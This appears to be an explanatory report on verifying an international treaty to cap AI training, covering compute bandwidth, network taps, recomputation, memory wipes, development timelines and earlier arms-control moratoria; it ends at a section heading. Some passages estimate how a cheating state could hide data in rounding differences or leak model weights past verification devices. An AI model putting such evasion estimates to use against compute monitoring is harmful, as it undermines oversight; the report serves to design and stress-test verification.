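# Limiting AI training before verification devices exist: preparation periods, interconnect removal and human intelligence

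## What would an AI agreement have to check, and which devices are missing?

An agreement to limit AI training would be a treaty that caps the size of the computations used to produce new AI models, much as arms control treaties cap missiles or warheads. No such treaty exists. The most detailed proposals centre on the United States and China. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that those two countries lead a coalition that would restrict the scale of training but leave today's AI applications in use. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards the unchecked development of AI as a threat to human survival.

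If the two governments signed such a text, neither could confirm that the other had kept its promise, because the banned activity would happen inside closed buildings, on chips that look the same whatever they are computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues compare several families of possible AI agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They class rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today, but expect a few years of serious work to change that. The parties lack *verification devices*, which are equipment in or beside AI servers that lets another party check what the servers do.

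### Training and inference

The model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a recipe for combining them with text to predict what comes next. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, has 671 billion parameters. *Training* is computation that changes the parameters to improve the model, and *inference* is running the finished model to produce outputs. Both use AI chips, which carry out huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Analysts count these chips in *H100-equivalents*, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100. A *rack* is a cabinet of chips connected by very fast links, with a total capacity of about 100 H100-equivalents. The largest data centres hold thousands of racks.

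In a training step on the sentence "The capital of Peru is Lima", a rack runs its copy of the model on the first five words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, perhaps 20 per cent to "Lima". The rack then works backwards through the calculation to find the direction and strength of the change to each parameter that would have made "Lima" more likely. This set of corrections is called the *gradient*.

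One rack would take far too long to get through the text that a large model needs, so developers run many copies of the model side by side, each on different text. The copies have to remain the same model, which means that the racks must pool their gradients before they apply them. In its simplest form the update is

new parameters = old parameters − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

where g₁ to g_N are the gradients from the N copies and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Developers use more elaborate update rules, but the exchange is the same. Each gradient has one entry for every parameter, so at every step each copy sends and receives a message about as long as the model itself.

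Now a user types "What is the capital of Peru?" into a chatbot. The question goes to one rack, which runs the model forward and produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model's parameters don't change, and the other racks aren't involved.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate how much more bandwidth training needs than inference for DeepSeek-R1. At two bytes per parameter, one gradient is about 1.34 terabytes, so sending one and receiving another during a ten-second training step takes an average of some 260 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips doing inference, at 10,000 tokens per second per chip and two bytes per token, needs about 1.4 megabytes a second, or close to 200,000 times less. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call these figures imprecise, but the errors would have to be a factor of many thousands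 to erase the difference. In a small test on four older chips, they measured around one gigabyte a second between machines during training and ten kilobytes a second during inference.

Data centres have separate networks for these two kinds of traffic. The *interconnect*, or backend network, is the high-speed network between racks, and it carries the gradients. The *frontend network* is the ordinary network that carries prompts, responses and stored models into and out of the racks. Because training depends heavily on the interconnect, some proposals would disconnect it.

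The chips are much less specialised than the networks. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification work points out that most chips that run AI models can also train them. An inspector who counts the chips in a data hall therefore learns how much computing power the owner has, but not whether the owner is following the rules. Several firms now sell chips designed for inference, which would probably be inefficient at training. MIRI thinks a determined state might still train models on them, unless the designers had set out to prevent it.

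### Finding the chips and checking their use

The parties to an agreement would have to find all the AI chips and check how owners use the chips they have found, and these two tasks call for different tools. *Declared compute* means AI chips whose existence and location a state has disclosed to the other parties, and *covert compute* means chips it has hidden. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, made much the same distinction between unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training.

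Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND research institute, that an owner's report of what declared chips did is not enough. Someone has to establish that the report is true, that the work in it complied with the rules, and that the chips did no other large job. For covert compute, someone has to rule out large hidden clusters. A state that wanted to cheat would look for the check it was most likely to evade, so the arrangement is about as strong as its weakest check. Excellent monitoring of declared data centres would do little to prevent cheating if a rival could easily build a secret one.

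Finding chips is the easier of the two tasks. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that, unlike data and algorithms, computing hardware is physical and usually kept in large clusters, and others can count it and control who gets it. A few companies design the chips and a few factories make them. MIRI thinks inspectors could visit data centres and count chips almost at once if the parties granted access.

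The best-known estimates of what would escape such a search come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose *Plan A* describes a joint US–Chinese regime. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group thinks the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. *Plan A* estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80 per cent interval and assumes competent work on both sides. The group's members disagreed about the modelling, so the figures are best read as informed guesses. Even a small share can be a lot of computing power. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for detection, while Baker and colleagues call a cluster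 large-scale when it has the power of thousands of high-end chips.

Present tools cannot verify how a state uses its declared compute. *National technical means* are the satellites, signals interception and other sensors that a state operates without the other side's cooperation. They can detect a new data centre and the power station beside it, but Harack and colleagues conclude that they reveal only the broad shape of a rival's investments and very little about its computations. For example, a data centre running chatbots looks like one training models in a satellite image.

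### What the devices would do

A *network tap* copies the data that passes along a cable. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes taps on the frontend network that turn everything entering or leaving a group of racks into hashes, and only the hashes go to the other state. A hash is a short fingerprint of data. Nobody can work back from it to the original, but any change to the original produces a different hash. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes taps on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world.

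*Recomputation* tests whether the recorded traffic was what the owner claims. The checking state picks past outputs at random, and a separate set of computers runs the declared model on the same inputs to see whether it produces the same outputs. The sample can be small if cheating takes many steps. If the checkers repeat one output in a thousand and 5,000 outputs are false, the chance that they miss all the false ones is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7 per cent.

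A *memory wipe* fills a rack's memory with random data, and the rack must then return samples of it within a time limit. If it returns the right data quickly enough, it had no room left for anything else. A training run has to store its accumulated changes to the model somewhere, and a wipe would erase them.

*Security features built into chips* would help to prove what the chips had done. Secure boot prevents a chip from running any system software that the parties have not approved, and the approved software could log the chip's work. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows to the other. Nvidia and other makers already sell chips with versions of both, but no version yet could resist tampering by a government that physically holds the chip. Baker and colleagues warn that states might have to replace insecure chips.

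Cankaya's design combines several of these devices, as the question about Peru shows. A tap hashes the question as it goes in and the answer as it comes out, without identifying which bytes belong to which conversation. The state that owns the data centre keeps the plain text on its own premises and recalculates the hashes to check that the tap has sent out nothing else. Weeks later, the other state draws those hashes at random. The owner then feeds the stored text and details of the model into auditing computers, which are in its data centre but have no open connection to the outside. There are at least three of these computers, one that each state trusts and one from a third party, and each runs the model again. If they all reproduce the answer and find the model on the approved list, the only thing that leaves the room is a message that the sample raised no problem.

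If the owner cannot produce text that matches the hash, it fails the check outright. A different answer on the second run is harder to judge. The declaration could be false, or the chips could have added long lists of numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and can slightly alter the result. Engineers would have to remove that variation or keep records good enough to reproduce it.

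### Why secrecy makes the devices hard to build

A foreign inspector with full access to the computers could settle most of these questions quickly, but no government would agree to that. The same machines hold a company's model weights, the training methods that give it its lead, and its users' private conversations. A rival could copy the weights and start using them the same day. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency–security tradeoff, in which the openness that would prove compliance also makes a state less secure. The tradeoff is much more severe for checking how computers are used than for checking where they are. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The address of a data centre is likewise of limited value to a competitor.

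Software could do some of the checking without exposing secrets. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) notes that human inspectors remember what they see, whereas both sides can read a program in advance and check that it passes on only the agreed result. This already works between parties on reasonable terms. The non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have used Confidential Computing to run agreed code on data that they kept private from one another. Harack doubts that the same technology would withstand attack by the United States or China, because its designers built it for commercial use, not to resist a great power.

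A program is only as trustworthy as the machine that runs it. Cankaya assumes that the inspected state conspires with its companies to hide a violation, and that the inspecting state conspires with its own companies to steal secrets. Either state could tamper with a chip before delivery. Researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which leaves the layout untouched and is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

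The auditing room has three computers because Cankaya gives up on a chip that everyone trusts and instead has each side check the other's machine against its own. Both sides need to trust only simple parts, such as glass fibre splitters, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. This arrangement can still leak information through the timing of messages. A rigged machine can also leak one bit by returning a different result from the others, so the parties would have to agree beforehand how many faults to tolerate.

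An essayist in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and foreign policy, argues that progress on detection makes the conflict between verification and secrecy worse, because better analysis of a rival's AI activity also exposes more of what the rival was entitled to keep private.

The devices will take time to develop even though many of their parts are already on sale. Cankaya's system would use off-the-shelf components wherever possible, but both states would have to attack it in trials, repair it, and learn to recognise its ordinary false alarms. Otherwise they might excuse every mismatch as a malfunction, which would let a state cheat with little risk, or treat every software bug as a violation, which would soon end the agreement. A state that wanted to cheat could also practise on a private replica and attack the real system only once its method worked reliably. Estimates of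 the time needed range from one or two years to several.

### The preparation period

The *preparation period* is the time between the conclusion of an agreement and the installation of working verification devices. An *interim measure* is a limit or check that the parties can apply during that time without new devices. One example is disconnecting the interconnect, which restricts how much data can move between racks. This doesn't involve inspecting the data, so it reveals few secrets and doesn't require mechanisms for establishing mutual trust. It is disputed whether such a crude measure would be enough. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call network limits promising, while Cankaya expects that coarse measures, such as the ratio of training to inference, will not stop a state determined to cheat.

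People are the other resource available from the start. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of intelligence agencies as separate layers of verification. They consider each relatively simple or at least familiar to governments, but rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear. A *whistleblower* here is an insider who reports a violation on their own initiative, and *human intelligence* is the wider category of information from people, including recruited agents and defectors.

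How reliable these substitutes must be depends on how long the preparation period lasts. States might accept weak checks for six months but refuse them for five years. What the parties could do in the meantime, and how much it would slow a forbidden training run, are mostly engineering questions. The history of secret weapons programmes can help in judging how well spies, defectors and whistleblowers could stand in for the devices, since some people inside those programmes have talked.

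## How long would it take to get verification devices working?

Published estimates vary in large part because authors mean different things by a working device. Engineers could have a prototype running in one laboratory within months, but building a system that the American and Chinese governments both trust, and installing it across both countries' data centres, is a far larger job.

### The published estimates

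In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten estimated that the monitoring equipment in *Plan A* would take one to two years to get ready. The blog's author had written some of the scenario's text and had recently recommended grants to organisations developing the equipment, so this is the view of a well-informed supporter. The estimate covers only the technology. Under the plan, the two countries would also have to move their chips into licensed data centres, where auditors would check the installation.

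Harack and colleagues, writing a year earlier, expected a few years of serious work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concluded that the vast majority of candidate methods needed years of research and development, with a few exceptions. Inspectors could start counting chips at once, and limits on the bandwidth between groups of chips would probably need only minor changes to existing technology. The third exception was one version of a device called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip. It can save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip exchanges data with, and its enclosure can destroy the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test this version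 in under two years, not including the time needed to fit it to existing chips.

In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer (2026) asked which measures governments could put in place securely with one year of lead time. The answers are based on about a week of research, which Clymer first wrote up as a private document for people in the field.

| Measure | What it does | Ready with a year of lead time? |
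|---|---|---|
| Interconnect removal | Disconnects the high-speed cables between racks | Yes |
| Bandwidth limiters | Cap the data going into and out of a rack | Yes, down to about 100 kilobytes a second |
| Recomputation | Repeats a sample of outputs on separate computers | Probably, but perhaps not precisely enough to keep undeclared data below 1% of traffic |
| Memory wipes | Overwrite everything a rack has stored | Maybe impractical, since more than 99.99% of the memory has to go |
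| Proof of work or memory | Compares what the declared inference needs with what the racks can do | Probably, though nobody had demonstrated a robust version |

For the last of these, the checkers rerun a sample of the declared inference, measure how much computing time or memory it takes, and work out how much all the declared inference must have needed. If the racks have much more capacity than that, the owner could be using the rest for something else.

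Clymer would be confident of a substantial slowdown in training only if governments achieved at least one of the following: a proof that accounts for more than 95 per cent of the computation, memory wipes every few minutes, or recomputation so precise that less than 0.01 per cent of the output could carry undeclared data. Clymer knew of no prototype that reached any of these levels. In a later edit, after talking to more people, Clymer thought it feasible to develop the measures at short notice and expected prototypes of some of them within a few months, with proof of memory and recomputation most likely to work.

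### Design and prototypes

Milton (2026), in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, estimated in August that about 15 engineers worldwide were working full time on verification devices, on fewer than a dozen projects, and that the field had spent less than £15 million in total. Tom Milton runs Amodo Design, a Sheffield engineering firm that develops these devices, and is open about his commercial interest in persuading the British government to fund more of them.

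In August 2026, Amodo Design was still building its main pilot. The pilot combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to the firm's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The recomputation method, DiFR, has to tolerate small rounding differences between honest runs.

That tolerance is a weakness, because an owner could hide data in differences that look innocent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that current methods leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token, out of a theoretical maximum of about 17. That is a little over half of one per cent, more than 50 times what Clymer would accept. A cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, which assumes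 that the owner controls every output. The room for hidden data could also shrink a great deal, because the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that makes a model's calculations exactly repeatable, reportedly with very little loss of speed.

The same paper includes a design for a gateway that would hash all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the labour. So far they have only simulated it in software, at about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other engineers have built packet-processing equipment that runs at that speed, so the gap is due more to the simulation than to any physical limit. A working gateway would still need guards and sensors to ensure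 that no traffic could leave the building by another route, and the design does not cover those.

Memory wipes have had the most informative test. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a method in which the machine fills the space being wiped with data calculated from a seed that the checkers supply. It then has about a thousandth of a second to return each sample of that data. An owner who had kept something else in that space would have to recalculate the missing number. In the version for ordinary memory, this takes at least 65,536 steps, and the processor can manage only about 40,900 in the time allowed. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, the engineers wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached disk.

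A server is much harder. To produce numbers that are slow enough to recalculate, the machine has to compute about 2,000 times as many as it keeps. On the firm's H200 server, the original method would have needed about 61 hours to fill 130 gibibytes. Splitting the memory into chunks cut the estimate to about 43 minutes for one tray of a GB200, a later Nvidia system, but that excludes the disks. A one-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second slowed to an average of about 160 and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill. Amodo Design extrapolated from that single drive that a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk could take more than 24 hours.

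If a wipe takes 24 hours and happens once a week, the rack is out of service for a seventh of the time. A 43-minute wipe once a day would take up about 3 per cent of the time, which an owner might accept. Both schedules are far less frequent than a wipe every few minutes. The firm plans to try writing to several drives in parallel. It is also considering data centres that keep their disks outside the trays, so that a wipe would only have to cover the faster memory.

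### Adversarial testing and acceptance

Once the parts work together, skilled attackers have to try to defeat them. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month project to do this on two servers with 16 H100s between them, at a government-funded research institute that uses the machines for real work. Lucid, a start-up, builds the system and the institute attacks it. The institute writes the test plan without showing it to Lucid beforehand, and the results become public even if the system fails. Among other things, the system has to detect if someone moves the chips or network traffic exceeds the approved level, and it has to estimate computing work from power consumption to within 10 per cent.

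Lucid Computing says the outcome will not be good enough for a treaty. Nobody knows how to scale the arrangement from two servers to 100,000 chips, and Lucid expects the hardest parts to be the number of devices in the path of the traffic and proving that each one was installed correctly. According to Lucid's account of Amodo Design's progress report on the field, researchers have made good progress on the algorithms, but work on the security of recomputation servers, on assurance that taps are properly in place, and on physical security and audits is not on track. Nobody has started attacking recomputation.

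Both governments would then have to accept the system, and the length of this stage is the hardest to estimate. Neither is likely to rely on tests by its rival's engineers, so each would want to repeat them with its own, including specialists in state-level hacking whose methods it would rather not reveal. They would also have to agree in advance what happens when a check fails. Cankaya wants a series of steps, each disclosing more than the one before, that reliably ends in a finding of either technical error or deliberate cheating. The steps have not been settled, and Cankaya has asked specialists in nuclear, chemical and biological verification what they should be.

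Chinese engineers have had little part in this work. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a 2026 workshop in Berkeley where about 40 researchers and representatives of companies and non-profits mostly agreed on what a minimal system should contain. They also found that China had essentially no community working on AI treaty verification. If Chinese officials first saw the design after signing an agreement, their review could easily take as long as the original testing.

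### Manufacture and installation

How quickly factories could supply the devices depends on where in the data centre they go. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (April 2026), Cankaya estimated that taps at the edge of a data centre, where a few fibre cables leave the building, would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the facility's price. Taps on the optical cables inside would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, and would have to handle so much traffic that the parties would probably phase them in and record only random samples. Similar equipment already monitors automated trading at the German stock exchange.

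Copper cables, which data centres use for the short links within racks, are a bigger obstacle because a simple splitter cannot copy an electrical signal as it copies light in a fibre. Copper taps would need new electronics and the cooperation of the companies that make switches or signal boosters, and Cankaya expects it would take at least a year before manufacture could begin. A system without copper taps could go into production much sooner, but it would not capture what chips in the same rack send one another. Cankaya also lists as unresolved whether manufacturers could make enough secure taps, even for fibre.

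If every rack needs a device, installation time depends mostly on the number of racks and how many can be fitted each day. Clymer puts Google's computing capacity in late 2025 at roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, or 30,000 racks at 100 per rack. Fitting devices to all of them would take 300 days at 100 racks a day, or 60 days at 500 a day. These rates are illustrative. If a joint crew, with engineers from each side watching the other's, could fit and check two racks a day, the slower schedule would need 50 crews and the faster one 250. Other companies' racks would need devices too, and to equip ten times as many racks within 60 days, the parties would have to find and train 2,500 crews.

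Devices at the edge of each building would need far fewer visits. Cankaya thinks that deployment should take weeks or months.

Adding up the stages gives a rough check on the published estimates. Eighteen months of adversarial testing and 60 to 300 days of installation add up to 20 to 28 months, without allowing for acceptance, manufacture or a failed test. Some stages could overlap, and governments in a hurry could spend many times what the field has spent so far. One to two years therefore looks achievable but optimistic for a system that rivals would trust. If the work continues at its present scale, it is safer to assume the few years that Harack and colleagues expected.

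### How long could governments afford to wait?

That depends on how soon AI systems become dangerous enough that a treaty would need to have stopped them. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward sharply. Everyone who worked on the update now thinks AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They put the chance of AI surpassing top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. A few months earlier, the project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out *Plan A*, had placed superintelligence in 2030 if governments did not act decisively.

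An agreement signed in January 2027 would have its devices in place between September 2028 and May 2029, by the rough sum above. If the new forecasts are right, that is too late, and the agreement would have to rely mostly on the interim measures to limit training.

Industry leaders have disagreed about how much time is available. Milton quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, spoke of one to two years and wished for the five to ten that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected. Governments could wait two years for good devices and lose little if they had five to ten, but if they had only one or two, the devices might not be ready in time.

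A partial slowdown may gain little time. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) and found that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic carried on with smaller-scale research, and the decision did not bind its competitors. An agreement between governments would reach much further, but the time gained could still be much shorter than the delay to a training run. For a two-year wait to be tolerable, the interim measures would have to cover every large developer, and they would probably have to slow research as well as the biggest runs.

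Clymer thinks one year of effective restraint could be enough. Governments would spend a first year preparing the stricter measures and would apply them when the agreement took effect. Efficient training under those measures would require new algorithms, and Clymer guesses that developers would need at least another year to invent them, if they could do so at all. Governments could keep working on verification during that second year. By the time the measures began to fail, governments would have had two years, which might be long enough to produce more robust, general-purpose security features on the chips themselves.

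The second year of this plan fits well with Scher and Thiergart's estimate for FlexHEG. The first year is more of a problem because it comes before the limits take effect. The governments would have to either start work a year before the agreement or leave training unrestricted while they build the measures.

The guess about algorithms is also fragile because it depends on the assumption that AI is not yet doing much of the research. Clymer writes that "all bets are off" if an agreement begins when AI can already invent algorithms quickly. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts mainly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one leading laboratory.

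### The rush before limits begin

A long preparation period could also make things worse. If the parties announce that a cap on training will start once the devices are ready, every developer has a reason to finish its largest run before then. If the cap spares existing applications, as the rule from Scher and colleagues does, a model completed the day before it starts would keep its value, and competitors who had not finished theirs could no longer catch up. A state that planned to cheat could use those months to hide chips.

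The amount of training at stake is very large. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. An H100 performs something like 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, and 300 days is about 2.6 × 10⁷ seconds. Over the slower installation schedule, 3 million H100-equivalents could therefore perform

3 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 × 10⁷ ≈ 3 × 10²⁸

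operations, or about 30,000 times the cap. No company would put its whole fleet into one run for ten months, but a run that used one per cent of this total would still be 300 times over the cap.

The simplest way to prevent a rush is to apply the cap from the day of signature. The parties would then need some way to enforce it immediately, however crude. They could also backdate the cap to the opening of negotiations and forbid the use of any model over the cap trained since then. That would remove the reward for rushing during the talks, but each side would need reliable records of what the other had trained and when, and developers might start rushing as soon as they heard rumours of talks.

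Scher and colleagues propose starting verification before new devices are ready. Their agreement would be phased in gradually, and once it was fully in place, inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones could go ahead freely. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms for the chips. Once these were ready, owners could use their chips for a wider range of safe work, with fewer intrusive visits.

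In this scheme, the limit starts without new devices, which later make it cheaper and less intrusive to verify. Some go further and argue that inspectors would make new devices unnecessary. A drawback of the gradual build-up is that every stage the parties announce in advance creates its own deadline, so the cap on training would have to come early to avoid setting off the same rush.

### Starting before there is an agreement

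Engineers could design the devices and test them adversarially before a treaty is signed, because the chips, money and skilled people they need don't depend on one. In the rough sum above, testing takes 18 of the 20 to 28 months. If engineers finished it before the signing, two to ten months of installation would remain, plus manufacture and whatever time the two governments needed to satisfy themselves about the devices.

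On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They wrote that the world lacks these tools today. Milton puts the number of signatories at more than 1,300, and Amodo Design says they include leading figures from all the major developers.

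The sums involved are small for governments. Milton thinks a project costing £10 million would put Britain at the front of the field. He suggests that Britain's AI Security Institute start by reviewing existing pilots and trying to disguise training as inference on them, then set up its own team. Milton heads a firm that would benefit, so he may be too hopeful about what £10 million can buy, but so little has been spent so far that there is a lot of room for improvement.

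Some of the work takes too long to leave until a crisis. Scher and Thiergart list several tasks that have to start early, including developing FlexHEG devices, data centres that both sides trust for recomputation, and chips that can only do inference, as well as tracking existing chips and their supply chain. New AI hardware takes years to reach the market, so if governments asked for a security feature only when they signed an agreement, the chips already in use would lack it throughout the preparation period and would need retrofitted devices instead.

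Early work will speed up acceptance much less unless China takes part in it. Cankaya reports that participants at the Berkeley workshop discussed when and how to bring in Chinese researchers, and did not agree on how much a finished system would change political leaders' minds. Milton has proposed that governments and companies run joint experiments, followed by international ones in 2027. If Chinese engineers joined these experiments, each side could attack the equipment and learn its ordinary faults before either had to rely on it.

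## How did earlier arms agreements manage before full inspection was in place?

Governments have often limited weapons before they could fully inspect one another. Some relied on an informal pause or chose limits that satellites could check. Others partly disabled the equipment while they negotiated a fuller agreement. Five such arrangements, four nuclear and one chemical, lasted from about a year and a half to more than five years. Two collapsed, and both times one side openly quit.

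### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop American nuclear tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open, if the Soviet Union stopped too. Khrushchev accepted the date. In the two months before it, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out extensive test series, as Richards and Zavales (1996) recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. Announcing a cap on AI training in advance would encourage a similar rush to train models before it took effect.

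The pause held for almost three years without any agreed inspection. Each side relied on its own instruments, which could detect explosions in the atmosphere or the ocean fairly easily. Underground tests were harder to identify because their seismic waves resemble those of earthquakes. That summer a conference of experts had recommended a network of about 170 monitoring posts on land and ten ships, but it was never built. The experts had expected it to identify 90 per cent of underground explosions of five kilotons or more (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). Inspectors would have had to visit the sites of the rest, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100.

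These estimates rested on a single underground test of 1.7 kilotons. After a few more tests, the Americans announced that the network would be reliable only down to about 20 kilotons. An Air Force seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero.

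Part of the error came from converting the magnitude of a seismic signal, m, into the yield of the explosion in kilotons, Y. The American estimates apparently used

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log₁₀ Y

but later measurements at the main Soviet test site gave

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

In 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, the lowest level it thought it could police. The first formula converts that magnitude to about 19 kilotons and the second to about 2.5, so the limit would have been nearly eight times stricter at the Soviet site than the United States believed.

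The two sides also haggled over the number of inspections. In 1961 the United States wanted 20 visits a year to Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three. By the end of 1962 the Americans were asking for eight to ten, and Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, report that Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev would not go above three, and he later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither side based its number on seismology. Each government was deciding how much doubt it would accept, and opponents of a ban could always raise the standard by describing another way to cheat. One physicist calculated that a tester could muffle an explosion by a factor of 300, while an official panel thought ten was more likely.

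By then the moratorium was over. The Soviet Union had resumed testing on 1 September 1961, with a series that it had obviously been preparing for some time. The US government had not let its weapons laboratories buy cable, in case this looked like a plan to break the moratorium. The United States carried out a small underground test two weeks after the Soviet resumption but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research for their series during the moratorium. The moratorium had stopped test explosions but not the preparation for them, which left the Soviet Union well ahead when it ended. France, which was not bound by the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960 and gave the Soviet government one of its pretexts for resuming.

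The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. More than 1,500 underground tests followed over the next three decades. Seismology improved quickly once the American government funded it. The field had been receiving about $0.7 million a year in national support before it got the roughly $18 million that an official panel had recommended. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the American government had wanted in 1963. In hindsight, a comprehensive ban would have had to rely on imperfect checks for only a few years before the technology caught up. The negotiators could not have known that, and people judging a prototype verification device today cannot know how soon it will be good enough.

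### SALT I, 1972

American and Soviet leaders signed the SALT I Interim Agreement on 26 May 1972 as a five-year stopgap while they negotiated a fuller treaty. It barred both countries from starting to build new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July and capped Soviet submarine-based launchers at 950. Neither country admitted inspectors. According to a State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, intensive research had gone into ways of verifying an agreement without access to the other side's territory. The agreement relied on national technical means, such as satellites, and each party promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide anything.

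This worked because the negotiators limited things that satellites could count. A missile silo is large, takes a long time to build and stays in one place. The agreement left out mobile missiles, which are much harder to count. The United States had wanted to ban them for that reason, according to a treaty collection from the Aerospace Corporation (2021).

Questions about compliance went to a joint commission that met in private at least twice a year. The State Department described the commission's work in a July 1979 report, printed with hearings of the US Senate. In 1973 American analysts noticed silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet launch sites, which would have broken the agreement if they were for missiles. Soviet officials replied that the silos were control centres. The evidence gradually confirmed this, and Washington closed the matter in early 1977, more than three years after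 raising it.

The Soviet Union also clearly breached the agreement once. It had to dismantle 51 old launchers by early 1976 to make room for new ones on submarines, and it missed the deadline for 41 of them. Soviet officials admitted this before the Americans brought it up. They promised to finish by 1 June and agreed that no more submarines with replacement launchers would begin sea trials until then, and they kept both promises. The delay did little harm, since a few dozen old launchers made almost no difference to forces of that size.

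Vague terms caused more trouble. The United States and the Soviet Union had never agreed on what counted as a "heavy" missile, so the United States announced its own definition, and the Soviet Union then deployed a missile that exceeded it. The State Department accepted that this was not a violation. An interim limit on training would face a similar problem if the parties put off defining terms such as "training run".

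The fuller treaty, SALT II, followed in 1979 but was never ratified. According to the reference article *SALT Treaties*, both sides still formally observed its main limits until 1986, although by then the United States was accusing the Soviet Union of violations. In all, interim arrangements had lasted 14 years.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993–1997

The Chemical Weapons Convention was designed with a long gap between signing and taking effect. States began signing it in January 1993, but it could not take effect for at least two years, and then only 180 days after the 65th ratification. It entered into force on 29 April 1997. In the meantime, a preparatory commission in The Hague set up a secretariat, trained inspectors and worked out their procedures. Inspections could not yet begin, and states with chemical weapons could keep them. The main restraint on signatories was the general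 rule of treaty law that a state should not defeat the purpose of a treaty it has signed.

Inspections began within weeks of the Convention's entry into force. India had publicly denied having chemical weapons, but the duty to make a declaration then led it to disclose a stockpile. At least one secret arsenal had therefore lasted through the four years of preparation.

Governments could tolerate this delay because most of the stockpiles were decades old and a few more years made little difference to the threat. If AI training went unrestricted for that long, developers could train several generations of models before the first inspection.

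### Iran's centrifuges, 2013–2015

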